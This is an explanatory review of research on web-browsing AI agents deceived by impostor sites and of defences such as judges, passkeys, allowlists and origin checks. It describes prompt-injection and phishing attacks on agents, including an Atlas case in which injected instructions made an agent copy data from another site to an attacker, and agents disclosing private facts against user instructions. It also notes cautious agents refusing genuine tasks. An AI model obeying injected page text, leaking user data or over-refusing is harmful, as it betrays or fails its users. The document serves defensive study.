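In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source agent frameworks on AgentBait, a set of web tasks with deceptive content. All five ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers combined five kinds of persuasion with four harmful outcomes, such as giving away a card number or downloading malware, and varied how each trick related to the user's request. They placed each of the resulting 100 combinations in five settings, including online shopping and job applications, making 500 tasks.

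The attacks succeeded 67.5 percent of the time on average. When the deceptive content claimed to come from a trusted organisation or contact, the average was 75.8 percent, and the rate exceeded 80 percent for two of the frameworks, Agent-E and Browser Use. Removing words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from those pages lowered the success rate by an average of 14.3 percent, so the agents were evidently giving weight to words that anyone can type.

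Each task's prompt included some background facts, such as a bank's real domain. The researchers varied whether the page contradicted those facts and whether the harmful action fitted the user's goal. The table gives average success rates across the five frameworks.

| | Action conflicts with the goal | Action goes beyond the goal | Action matches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page contradicts the facts | 53.4% | 72.4% | 81.0% |
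| Page doesn't contradict the facts | 55.4% | 75.2% | Not counted as an attack |

When the agents had facts that contradicted the page, the success rate fell by only 2 to 3 percentage points. The agents did worst when the page contradicted the facts but asked for something the user wanted done. An agent on the fake ExampleCorp page would be in the same position if it knew the company's site was example.com and had instructions to pay the bill.

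To make agents use such facts, Wu, Hong and colleagues built Supervisor, a program that sits between the model and the browser and runs two checks before a risky action:

- **Does the page fit the facts?** A language model compares the form or button, and the text around it, with the background facts. If the facts give one email address for a job application, for example, Supervisor should block a form that sends it to another.
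- **Does the action fit the goal?** Supervisor works out from the user's request which actions are allowed (browsing, risky clicks or submitting content) and how sensitive the submitted information may be. It blocks anything beyond those limits.

Supervisor reduced attack success by an average of 78.1 percent, which would bring the 67.5 percent rate down to roughly 15 percent. The choice of model inside Supervisor made little difference. On a sample of 100 tasks, attacks still succeeded between 16.6 and 18.2 percent of the time with seven different models, one of which had only 8 billion parameters.

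The defence only slightly impaired ordinary browsing. On 500 tasks, the agents' completion rate fell from 81.7 to 79.0 percent, and tasks took 7.7 percent longer. AGrail, the next most effective defence in the comparison, cut attack success by 63.9 percent but lowered completion to 72.4 percent. A prompt telling agents to verify a website's authenticity had almost no effect on ordinary tasks but protected agents least. Similarly, general safety advice barely helped in CredLeakBench, although a one-sentence warning worked well on ScamWorld's visibly flawed sites.

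These results depend on the facts in the prompt. Supervisor can also call an outside service to check whether a link is safe, but the researchers left this off because they hosted the test pages themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a second judge can make good use of a known domain, much as agents did in CredLeakBench when told to compare domains. It doesn't show that the judge can work out the right domain by itself.

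The missing figure in the table is a serious gap for impersonation. Wu, Hong and colleagues did not count a case as an attack if the page contradicted nothing the agent knew and the action matched the user's goal. That excludes the case of an agent that has to pay an ExampleCorp bill but has never learned the company's domain. Supervisor would find no contradiction and no unauthorised action on the fake payment page, so it would presumably let the payment through.

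### Training a model to leave an imitation

In CredLeakBench, agents rarely managed to avoid a fake site and then log in at the real one. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to do this, starting with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They built pairs of computer tasks with the same goal, and one task in each pair contained a hazard.

One of the five kinds of hazard was an imitation website. The researchers replaced the official page that was open at the start of the task with a lookalike at another address. Before every action, a program read the current address. The run counted as unsafe if the agent clicked or typed anything on the imitation page. The agent could still use the address bar to reach the official site and complete the task.

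Kang and colleagues scored each run as:

score = completion × safety

Completion ranges from 0 to 1. Safety is 0 if the agent triggered the hazard even once and 1 otherwise. An agent that refuses to act gets no credit, because its completion score is 0.

The researchers used these criteria to choose examples for the model to copy. From 914 tasks with hazards, they kept 460 runs in which an agent had recognised the risk and completed the task safely. They added 2,199 successful runs on ordinary tasks and 81 refusals of requests that were harmful or impossible to complete safely. They later trained the model with rewards, but only on ordinary tasks, so this stage never rewarded it for leaving an imitation site.

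The table shows results on two outside benchmarks. OSWorld measures success on ordinary desktop tasks. OS-BLIND is Ding and colleagues' benchmark of harmless requests that lead to trouble, including their phishing tasks.

| Training examples | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND harms avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
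| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then practice with rewards | 54.2% | 64.3% |

The 81 refusals account for most of the large rise in avoidance, from 5.0 to 66.3 percent. The imitation pages contributed little, since adding all five kinds of hazard to the ordinary tasks raised avoidance by only 6.3 points.

OS-BLIND also counts a harm as avoided if the agent refuses the request or fails for some unrelated reason. The results therefore don't show how often the trained model left a phishing site and finished the task on the real one. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and report no separate score for the phishing tasks.

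The training did not reduce success on ordinary tasks. The hazard examples may have helped prevent a drop, because replacing them with more refusals lowered the OSWorld score from 49.7 to 43.2 percent. But OSWorld doesn't measure how readily an agent logs in to genuine sites, so the model could have become too suspicious of login pages without much effect on its score.

The method also requires the agent to know the official address, from the task or from memory, and models' memory is less reliable for smaller brands.

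### A judge that sees only the screenshot

In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to approve or reject an agent's clicks. Their system, DUDE, gives this model a screenshot, the user's task and the position of the proposed click. The model labels the click useful, useless or deceptive, and the agent may proceed only if the label is "useful".

In training, the judge received a penalty up to ten times larger for approving a deceptive click than for rejecting a useful one. Removing this weighting raised the share of dangerous approvals from 9.75 to 27.53 percent. After training, a separate model summarised the judge's remaining mistakes as written guidance, which became part of the judge's prompt.

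Very little of the test concerns a site's identity. Of its 1,407 screenshots, 497 show deceptive designs, which the researchers sort into pressure tactics, misleading presentation, emotional manipulation, and overlays that imitate the next step of a task. The overlays, which include fake system notifications, come closest to impersonation, but the researchers count deceptive screenshots by type of website, not type of deception, so the number of overlays is unclear. None of the four categories covers whether a site belongs to the company it names, and the judge doesn't receive the web address.

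The researchers ran three agents on 200 tasks, with either a small or a larger model as the judge.

| Agent | Measure | No judge | Small judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Deceived | 23.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| | Task completed | 43.5% | 35.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Deceived | 2.0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| | Task completed | 6.5% | 33.5% | 63.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Deceived | 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
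| | Task completed | 9.5% | 36.5% | 60.5% |

The evidence that DUDE prevents deception comes mainly from UI-TARS, because the other two agents were rarely deceived even without DUDE. They usually failed by clicking on something useless, and they completed more tasks with DUDE because the judge also rejected those clicks and the agents tried again. UI-TARS was more capable, and the small judge lowered its task completion by 8 points. The larger judge avoided this drop.

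A judge like this cannot detect a perfect copy, however well researchers train it. Suppose a fake login page looks exactly like the real one. The judge gets the same screenshot, task and click in both cases, so it must block both pages equally often, say *q* percent of the time. If the agent follows its decisions, the leak rate is 100 − *q* and the false-refusal rate is *q*. The balanced accuracy used in CredLeakBench is then:

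balanced accuracy = (*q* + (100 − *q*)) / 2 = 50

More training can change *q*, which makes the judge stricter or more lenient, but only additional information can raise the score above 50.

### Evidence from outside the page

A model given more information won't necessarily use it well. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that receive both a screenshot and a text description of the same page, such as an accessibility tree. In 120 tests on web pages, they changed one value in the text, left the screenshot unchanged, and asked the agents what was on the screen.

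The seven models read the screen correctly 85 to 93 percent of the time when they had only the screenshot. When they also had the altered text, they gave its false value in 41 to 79 percent of tests. In a separate sample, people who received the same conflicting information followed the text only 3 percent of the time. The problem also occurred on live websites without tampering. When a price ticker or clock had changed since the harness captured the text, four open models reported the outdated value in 38 to 88 percent of cases, although this part of the study had only 42 examples.

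Agents that relied on the screen alone were not safe either, but they had a different weakness. When the text description contained an element that was not on the screen, agents that clicked by screen position still acted on it in 84 to 100 percent of tests.

They also compared ways to stop an agent from clicking the wrong element when altered text gave that element the right name. The ranges below cover four open models.

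| Defence | Agent clicks the falsely named element | Agent fails to click the right one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98% | 96–100% |
| Instruction to trust the screenshot | 92–97% | 95–100% |
| Check the image of the element, and refuse if it doesn't match | 22–38% | 96–100% |
| Check the image, and look for the right element if it doesn't match | 28–43% | 56–75% |

The instruction had almost no effect here, although a similar one had worked well when GPT-5.4 only had to answer a question. Requiring a check before each click was much more effective. Refusing after a mismatch and searching for the right element both prevented many wrong clicks, but only searching helped the agent complete its task. When the two sources agreed, the search method changed the agents' results by no more than 4 points. Its main drawback was that it needed about two extra model queries per action, or three to six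 on crowded phone screens.

These experiments concern page elements, not site identity. A site's owner controls both the screenshot and the text, so agreement between them is no evidence of who the owner is. But the same design could work for addresses if the harness required a comparison between the browser's address and a known domain, and helped the agent find the real site when they don't match.

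*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the check outside the agent. It addresses cases where an agent clicks something other than what it intended because it misread the screen, someone altered the screenshot, or the screen changed before the click. The defence has two channels. One compares an image of the area around the click with stored examples of permitted and restricted buttons, and the other compares the agent's stated reasoning with descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. In the basic version, either channel can block the click.

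The two channels catch different mistakes. In a test with 20 ordinary-looking buttons such as "Send", the image channel caught none of the dangerous uses, while the reasoning channel caught all of them. On 260 real screenshots with simulated misclicks, a combined version blocked 87.4 percent of the wrong clicks, but it also blocked 11.2 percent of the correct ones. If those mistaken blocks were independent, about 30 percent of tasks with ten correct clicks would finish without an interruption (0.888^10). The check takes about 14 milliseconds per click.

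On the fake ExampleCorp page, both channels would probably approve the payment, because the button is an ordinary payment button and the agent's reasoning is that it's paying the user's electricity bill. The image channel also still relies on the screenshot. Moving a check outside the agent protects the check from some of the agent's mistakes but gives it no evidence about who owns the site.

Not every source of information outside the screenshot helps. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes INTACT, a system that uses browser data on which party created each element to limit what an agent can do with it. INTACT disrupted only 3.7 percent of tasks, but it relies on the site's owner being honest, so it doesn't cover an impostor who owns the whole site.

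### Attackers who know the defence

The tests of Supervisor, DUDE and the trained model all used fixed deceptive pages, which nobody revised after seeing what the defence had blocked. Wu, Hong and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. Zhang, Hua and colleagues chose deceptive designs that are representative of real websites rather than the most hostile ones they could make. Liu, He and colleagues say their analysis does not cover an attacker who crafts inputs to fool the classifier.

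Adapting an attack can make a large difference, as it did when Kong and colleagues rewrote the addresses that models had rejected in MalURLBench. If a judge reads the page, an attacker can also include text there to manipulate it, as in the prompt injection test on PhishLLM.

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small agent in a simulated web against another model that kept changing its prompt injections in response to the agent. When tested on 150 tasks against a stronger attacker not used in training, the trained agent's completion rate was 33.6 percent higher than the original model's. Similar training might help agents recognise crude imitations of websites, but it could not help with a perfect copy unless the agent also learned to check the address.

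## What can prove a site's identity without relying on its appearance?

Browsing agents often fail to compare a site's address with the real site's address. Software can make the comparison instead and enforce the result, regardless of how the model classifies the page. Such mechanisms exist for logins, site access, news files and payments, but each covers only part of what an impostor might want.

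### Logging in with a passkey

A passkey replaces a password with two linked cryptographic keys. When a user creates one for ExampleCorp, their device stores the private key under the domain example.com and gives ExampleCorp the matching public key. Under WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, a login then works as follows:

1. The page at example.com asks the browser for a login. It names example.com as the domain and supplies a challenge, a random value that ExampleCorp's server has just generated.
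2. The browser checks that the page really is on example.com or one of its subdomains. If it isn't, the login normally stops here.
3. The browser writes down the challenge and the page's true origin.
4. The device asks the user to approve, usually with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and signs the browser's record with the private key for example.com.
5. ExampleCorp's server checks the signature with the public key, then checks that the challenge and the origin are the right ones.

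The signature is:

signature = Sign(*k*, *a* ‖ *H*(*c*))

Here *k* is the private key, *c* is the browser's record of the challenge and origin, and *H*(*c*) is a hash of that record, a short value that changes if the record does. The device's own data, *a*, includes a hash of the domain, and ‖ joins *a* and *H*(*c*).

Suppose an agent is completely convinced by a fake ExampleCorp site at example-login.test. It still can't give the site a usable passkey signature. If the page requests the example.com passkey, the browser refuses at step 2, and if it requests one for its own domain, the device has none. The browser would still refuse if the impostor passed on a fresh challenge from the real ExampleCorp. Even if a browser flaw let a signature through, ExampleCorp's server would reject it because the record would contain the wrong origin.

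WebAuthn can also handle companies that have more than one genuine domain. A company can list its other domains in a file on its main one, where an impostor cannot add to the list, and browsers that support the feature will accept the same passkey on all of the company's listed domains.

This protection is easy to bypass if the account also accepts a password, because the fake page can show a password box and an agent that knows the password can fill it in. A passkey also doesn't protect a card number, which the fake ExampleCorp payment page can request without any login.

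### Password managers and what the model can see

Password managers can give ordinary passwords some of the same protection. They save each password with its site's address and offer to fill it in only where the address matches. A manager that follows this rule won't offer the password on a lookalike domain.

The rule stops helping once an agent can copy the password out as text, because the agent can then type it anywhere. The agents in CredLeakBench could do this because they held the account details themselves.

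Some newer systems keep the password out of the model's context, the text and images it is working from. According to 1Password, when Claude needs to sign in to a site, it sends a request to the password manager, which shows the user the requested login. If the user approves, 1Password fills in the page directly, and Claude stops reading the page until the login has gone through.

The pause in reading matters because some agents can read a password after a password manager has filled it in. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, asked agents what a user had typed into a password field. OpenAI's Atlas browser in Agent Mode and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome could both read the masked text. Without the pause, an agent could read a password on the genuine site and later type it into a fake one.

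Hiding a password from the model doesn't guarantee that the password will go to the right site. Something still has to compare the page's address with the address saved with the password, and products assign this check differently. In a Business Wire press release, 1Password says that its integration with the browser company Browserbase automatically picks the right credentials for each site to prevent phishing.

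OpenAI leaves part of the identity check to the user. On 2 December 2026, it began letting its "dots", assistants that keep working between chats, sign in to websites with saved logins. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security news article based on OpenAI's help pages, explains that 1Password users check the website's address in 1Password before approving the sign-in. The experiments with disguised addresses showed that people are poor at this check.

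After one approval, the dot stays signed in until the session expires. This reduces how often anyone has to judge an address. An impostor also cannot easily use the session, because browsers send a site's login cookies only to the domains they belong to. But staying signed in does not protect secrets that a user pastes into the chat or a document, which OpenAI advises against.

### Allowlists and permissions

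An allowlist limits an agent to sites that someone has already chosen. If an agent pays the same electricity bill every month, its harness can permit example.com and block everything else, including example-login.test. This works for repeated tasks but not for open-ended ones, such as comparing shops or gathering news, where nobody knows beforehand which sites the agent will need. A list can also be too broad. If it includes a hosting service's whole domain, the agent can open any customer's page there.

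Permission prompts resemble allowlists but are weaker evidence of a site's identity. An allowlist entry can come from a bank statement or a company's IT department, whereas a prompt appears after the agent has already chosen a site. If the user mistakenly approves a lookalike, the software will let the agent continue on it.

The table gives the main safeguards that three companies describe for their browsing agents.

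| | Google: Gemini in Chrome | OpenAI: cloud browser and dots | Anthropic: Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a new site | A separate model checks that the site is relevant; the user confirms visits to listed sensitive sites | The agent asks the user by default | Depends on the permission mode; Claude asks before opening financial sites |
| Signing in with a saved password | The user confirms; the model has no direct access to the password | The user approves; the model doesn't see a password from 1Password | The user approves; the model doesn't see a password from 1Password |
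| Paying | The agent tries to pause so that the user can approve or take over | The agent asks before payments and leaves money transfers to the user | Anthropic prohibits purchases |

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains Google's design. For each task, Chrome keeps a set of origins that the agent may read and a set where it may also click and type. Before the agent opens a new origin, a second model that doesn't see the web page decides whether the origin is relevant to the task. But the first release tracked only the sites where the agent could act. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) still described limits on origins and human approval of important actions as central to the design.

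A site can seem relevant to a task without belonging to the right company. The address example-login.test could look relevant to a task about logging in to ExampleCorp, and the second model receives no page content that might expose the fake. Chiba and colleagues didn't test Chrome, but their tests of domain names suggest that words in the address could also influence such a model.

Google's confirmation for banking and medical sites has a similar gap. It relies on a list of sensitive sites, which would presumably include a real bank's domain but not a newly registered lookalike. The agent might therefore ask the user before opening the real bank's site but not the fake one. Other checks, such as Safe Browsing or the confirmation before the agent uses a saved login, could still catch the fake.

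When the model writes an address itself, Chrome also requires that address to be a known, public one. Google added this rule to stop an agent from leaking private information inside an address. The rule should also block many invented domains, but probably not a lookalike that is already publicly known.

OpenAI's cloud browser runs on the company's computers and, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, starts without the user's own cookies and saved passwords. An agent that lands on a fake site therefore has less to give away until the user signs in somewhere. OpenAI says on the same page that it tests for phishing and other risks, but that its safeguards don't eliminate them all.

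By default, ChatGPT's cloud browser asks the user before using a site. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes two looser settings. In one, ChatGPT approves a site after checking its relevance and risk, so a model again makes the decision. The other always allows access, and OpenAI discourages it. For the desktop app, OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* tells users to check each new site before approving it.

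Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes, in which Claude asks before each action, screens its own actions and asks when necessary, or skips approvals. Self-screening is the default in the newer side panel. Even after a user permanently allows a site, Claude should ask before entering sensitive information there. Company administrators can set allowlists and blocklists that users cannot override.

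Anthropic's rules on sensitive data are not entirely clear. Under the permissions guide, Claude may enter it with explicit permission, but *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists "inputting sensitive data" as a prohibited action. The rules also change. Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported in early 2026 that Anthropic blocked banking sites entirely, but Claude now asks for permission to open financial sites. Anthropic's reported attack success rate of under 0.08 percent is for prompt injection, so it doesn't measure how often Claude would trust a lookalike site.

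Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests from the same period show only part of how Perplexity's Comet behaves. Comet typed text into pages when the user asked, but it would not enter passwords and could not read masked ones. It also read material from other sites embedded in a page, which matters for a different browser protection.

### The same-origin policy and the Washington study

Under the same-origin policy, a browser lets a script on one page read data from another page only if both have the same origin, meaning the same scheme, host and port (Wang, Chen and colleagues, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, 2026). If a user has the real ExampleCorp site open in one tab and a perfect copy in another, the copy's scripts cannot read the account details on the real page because the copy has a different origin.

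The rule doesn't prevent a person from reading something on one site and typing it into another. An agent can do the same automatically, and text on a page might lead it to. Roesner and Kohlbrenner at the University of Washington therefore tested whether seven browsers with AI agents kept sites separate. In January and February 2026, they built pages with facts about a fictional person's favourite animals, embedded some of the pages inside others, and asked the agents to summarise what they saw.

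Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Comet all read embedded content from a different origin. Microsoft's Copilot in Edge did not read embedded pages but could freely read other tabs. Firefox's AI mode was the most restricted because it received only the main page's text and could not take actions.

Users may want an agent to combine information from several sites, so reading across origins is not necessarily a fault. It becomes dangerous when a malicious page can also give the agent instructions. The researchers completed such an attack on Atlas, where the agent copied content from another origin into a form that sent it to the attacker's page. The attack worked whether the malicious page embedded the other page or was embedded in it. In the other three browsers, the agents had the access needed for this attack, but the researchers found no working prompt injection.

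The Atlas result matters less in practice because many sites with private data block other pages from embedding them, and because OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working. The underlying design question remains open. The University of Washington reported productive exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave, while OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond.

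Roesner and Kohlbrenner also describe a risk that needs no prompt injection. A fake bank site might give a false phone number. Even if the agent recognised the site as phishing, it could keep the number in its memory and offer it weeks later when the user asks how to call the bank. The researchers didn't test this exact case, but they found that several agents mixed facts from different sites. Comet, for example, combined animals from pages it had visited during the experiments.

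Wang and colleagues measured how often agents under attack carried private data from one site to another. They paired ten kinds of private page, such as email and banking, with five kinds of page that contained malicious instructions. In total, Atlas leaked data in 99 of 150 runs. It did so in 29 of the 30 runs with online forms, the only pages in the test that the attacker controlled completely. They ran each pair only three times, so the total is more informative than the result for any single pair.

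The researchers saw no leaks when they removed the malicious instructions and the agent visited the two sites one after the other. An impostor that only copies a site's appearance would therefore not get other sites' data this way, but it would still get whatever information the agent would submit to complete the task.

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which labels data with the origin where the agent read it and keeps the label when the agent rewrites the data. Before the agent types anything, SOPGuard compares the label with the destination. If the two differ, the user has to approve the entry. In their own benchmark, SOPGuard reduced violations to zero and increased running time by 2 to 6 percent.

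SOPGuard could also catch some impersonation. If an agent read an account number on example.com and tried to enter it at example-login.test, the origins would not match. But a card number from the user's instructions has no website of origin to compare. The check also treats www.example.com and example.com as different origins, so users might see many warnings about genuine pages and start approving them without thinking.

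Labels on typed data would also miss information that an agent reveals through its choices. An agent that registers through the user's trade union, for example, reveals the user's membership without typing it. In Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues' *AgentTell* (2026), agents learned a private fact like this on one site and then had to choose an option on another. The agents picked the option that matched the private fact in 61.1 percent of sessions, even though a neutral option was always available and the user had told them not to disclose personal details. Some of these matches would have occurred by chance.

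### Why browsers stopped showing company names

Extended-validation (EV) certificates were meant to identify the organisation behind a domain, which ordinary HTTPS certificates don't do. Before issuing an EV certificate, a certificate authority checks that the company legally exists and that the applicant acts for it. Browsers used to display the company's name beside the address or in place of it.

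In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained an EV certificate for it. The payments company of the same name is registered in Delaware. Carroll spent about $177 on the registration and certificate. At the time, Safari displayed only the company name, so his site appeared under the same name as the payments company. The certificate was accurate, because Carroll's company was real and had that name. Unlike a domain, which only one party can hold, a company name can be shared by companies registered in different places.

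The names also seemed to have little effect on users. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues at Google, 2019) reports a large field experiment that removed the EV display for some Chrome users. Most measures of their behaviour didn't change. Safari had stopped showing the names in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox moved them to a details panel in 2019.

An EV certificate contains a company's place of registration and registration number as well as its name. Software could check all three, where a person might only glance at the name, and so distinguish the two companies called Stripe. But an agent would have to know the right number, and a source that can supply it can usually supply the right domain too. Comparing domains is simpler and also works for the many genuine sites that have no EV certificate.

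### Signed news and publisher lists

A domain can show that a page came from a newspaper's website, but files and stories also circulate elsewhere. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for attaching a signed record to a photo, video or other file. The record can include who made the file, how they edited it, and a hash of its content. A program checks the file by verifying the signature, recalculating the hash, and confirming that the signer's certificate comes from an authority on a trusted list.

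A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has changed the protected content since. It doesn't prove that the content is true, and it covers only the signed file. A cloned newspaper page could include a genuine signed photograph, which would pass the check even though the false article around it was unsigned. Most news pages have no signed text, so a missing signature is weak evidence of a fake.

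An agent that sees only a screenshot can't make this check, because the screenshot is a new image without the signed record, and any site can draw a "verified" icon. The harness would have to fetch the original file and check it separately. Some publishers also put an invisible watermark in an image, which may survive a screenshot and lead a program back to the original record. Even then, the result applies only to that image, not to the article or masthead beside it.

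Publisher lists help verify the outlet rather than an individual file. The open format trust.txt lets a publisher post a text file on its own domain that lists its other websites, its social media accounts and the associations it belongs to. The associations can publish matching lists of their members. A cloned newspaper site could list an association in its own file, but the association's file would not list the clone's domain. A redirect, like those Endless Mayfly's operators used, involves no such confirmation from the destination site.

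A publisher list can't prove where an article came from if the agent has only a screenshot with no address. But the agent could use the list to find the domain of the outlet named in the masthead and look for the article there. If it finds the article on the genuine site, it no longer needs the screenshot. If it doesn't, the publisher may have removed the story, never published it, or put it behind a paywall.

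### Whether payment protocols identify the shop

In autumn 2025, payment and technology companies began publishing protocols for purchases by AI agents. The first versions did more to identify the agent and its user to the shop than to identify the shop to the agent.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has an agent sign its requests so that a shop can distinguish it from unwanted bots. The signature includes the shop's domain, so one shop can't reuse it at another. However, an agent that has mistaken example-login.test for ExampleCorp's site would sign a request for example-login.test, and the signature would be valid there.

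In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the shop signs the contents and price of the basket, and the user signs their approval. Neither can later deny the agreed terms, and nobody can change the price unnoticed. But the shop's signature identifies only the holder of a key. To connect that key to a known business, the first version relied on lists of approved participants, with other checks, such as domain ownership, planned for later.

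Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, the agent gives the shop a payment token that works only for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. This limits the damage from impersonation, because an impostor that obtained a token meant for ExampleCorp could not spend it with any other seller.

These protocols can keep out an impostor that has no account with a participating payment company. An account shows that a business passed that company's checks, though not necessarily that it is the brand on the page. A scam shop that trades under its own name, like some in ScamWorld, might also qualify for an account.

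The protocols also protect only payments that use them. If a fake shop shows an ordinary card form and the agent types in the user's card number, no protocol checks the shop. A harness could prevent this by keeping the card number from the model and paying only through an approved protocol, but the agent could then buy only from shops that support that protocol.

### What each mechanism covers

| Mechanism | What it proves or enforces | What it leaves uncovered |
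|---|---|---|
| Passkey | The login works only on the domain where the user created the passkey, or on others that domain lists | Card forms, false news, and accounts that also accept a password |
| Password manager that matches domains | The page's address matches the one saved with the password | Passwords that the agent can copy or the user types in by hand |
| Allowlist | Someone chose this site in advance | Genuine sites missing from the list, and harmful pages on listed sites |
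| Per-site permission | The user or a model approved this address | Approval of a lookalike |
| Same-origin policy | Scripts on one site cannot read another site's pages | Information that an agent carries between sites |
| EV certificate | A legally registered company with this name controls the domain | Other companies with the same name |
| C2PA signature | The holder of a key signed this file, and its protected content has not changed | Unsigned text around the file, screenshots, and whether the content is true |
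| Publisher list | The outlet or its association recognises this domain | Unlisted outlets, and articles seen without an address |
| Agent-payment protocol | The agent has authority to buy; in some versions, an approved seller agreed to the terms | Whether the seller is the brand on the page, and payments through ordinary card forms |

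## Should an agent ever trust a logo or masthead it cannot verify?

Passkeys, allowlists and signed files leave many pages uncovered, and on those a logo or masthead may be the only sign of who made the page. An agent can use it to navigate and to work out which organisation's address to look up, but shouldn't treat it as proof of identity, because anyone can copy it. Browser engineers and standards bodies have long taken this position for human visitors. Extending it to agents is an inference, and there is a reasonable case for some exceptions.

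### A claim is not proof

Wu and colleagues open their ScamWorld paper with a 2026 case in which a sponsored result at the top of a Google search led to an online shop that used the name of the supermarket chain ALDI and sold a television on wheels. The shop had no connection to ALDI's real domain, and its trust seals didn't include the name of an issuer. A visitor could tell from the name which company's domain to check, but the name was not evidence that ALDI ran the shop.

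Eric Lawrence, an engineer who has worked on Microsoft's browsers, wrote in *The Line of Death* (2017) that nothing in the page area "is to be believed". He also marked parts of the browser's own frame as unsafe. A site chooses its tab's title and icon, so an agent that receives a screenshot of the whole window may see a copied logo beside the browser's real buttons. In *Security Surfaces* (2025), Lawrence adds that browsers rarely show which parts of the screen people can safely rely on.

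The guidelines for browsers' security displays from W3C, which sets standards for the web, require that whatever a browser presents as a site's identity come from a validated certificate or the browser's own records. A browser may display a logo from a certificate only if the certificate is of the stricter kind that identifies the site's owner. A logo can therefore be evidence of identity when someone other than the site's owner has vouched for it.

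W3C also forbids browsers to present reassuring information in a form that a web page can imitate. In Lawrence's example from email, Outlook.com displayed its "trusted sender" notice in the same area as the message, so phishers drew their own. An agent's harness could repeat the mistake by putting the result of an identity check in the same block of text as the page, where a site's owner could type an identical line.

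According to Chromium, the address is often the only signal that users can reasonably rely on. But Stark (2019), a Chrome engineer, argued in *The URLephant in the Room* that addresses work poorly for this purpose. *Communications of the ACM* quoted Stark as saying that site identity "is not a solved problem".

### What a copied logo does to the odds

Suppose an agent follows a link in an unexpected email to a page with ExampleCorp's logo, and there is a 30 percent chance that the page belongs to an impostor. The odds are then 3 to 7. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after the agent observes something about the page:

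odds after = odds before × P(observation | impostor) / P(observation | genuine)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often the agent would observe the same thing on impostor pages and on genuine ones. If every page of both kinds has the logo, the ratio is 1 and the suspicion stays at 30 percent. An address on ExampleCorp's official list is much more informative. If 0.1 percent of impostor pages and 99.9 percent of genuine ones have such an address, the ratio is about 0.001, and the suspicion falls to about 0.04 percent. (An impostor might have such an address if, for example, ExampleCorp let a listed domain expire and someone else bought it.)

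The table gives more examples, all starting from a suspicion of 30 percent. The figures are illustrative, not measurements.

| What the agent observes | Share of genuine pages | Share of impostor pages | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brand's logo | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| An address on the official list | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| An address missing from a nearly complete list | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
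| An address missing from a list that omits a tenth of genuine pages | 10% | 99.9% | 81% |
| A visible flaw in the design | 2% | 20% | 81% |
| No visible flaw | 98% | 80% | 26% |

Even if a list of genuine addresses omits a tenth of genuine pages, a match lowers the chance that the page is fake to about 0.05 percent. Because of these omissions, a page whose address doesn't match still has almost a one in five chance of being genuine, so the agent should look for more evidence before it abandons the task.

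An agent can also go wrong by treating features copied together as independent evidence. Suppose a logo, a colour scheme, a layout and a trust seal each have a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If the agent treats them as independent, it will multiply the four ratios and lower its suspicion from 30 percent to under 3 percent. But someone who copies a page's code can get all four at once. If the four always appear together, their combined ratio is also 0.5, and suspicion should fall only to 18 percent.

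### The case for some trust

Most pages are what they appear to be. If one page in 1,000 is an impostor, an agent that accepts every familiar logo will be right 99.9 percent of the time. It is right this often because impostors are rare, since the logo itself doesn't change the odds that a page is genuine. The risk also grows with the number of tasks. An agent that logged in to 1,000 pages, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of being an impostor, would have a 63 percent chance of giving a password to at least one impostor.

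A better argument for some trust is that many genuine organisations are on no reference list. An agent that dealt only with listed sites could not order from a village bakery. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives similar reasons for not relying on a list of well-known sites, since people use many others and frequent false alarms can train them to click through warnings without thinking. Such a list isn't fully safe either, because a link on a trusted domain can redirect to an attacker's. In CredLeakBench, cautious agents' refusals also left many genuine tasks undone.

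Browser records can help identify unlisted organisations. W3C recommends that browsers let users see whether they have visited a site before and whether they have a saved login for it. It also mentions petnames, private labels that users give to sites they know. An impostor can copy the bakery's logo but can't make the browser attach the user's label to a different domain. An agent could use the same records to recognise a bakery it had paid last month, though they wouldn't help on a first visit.

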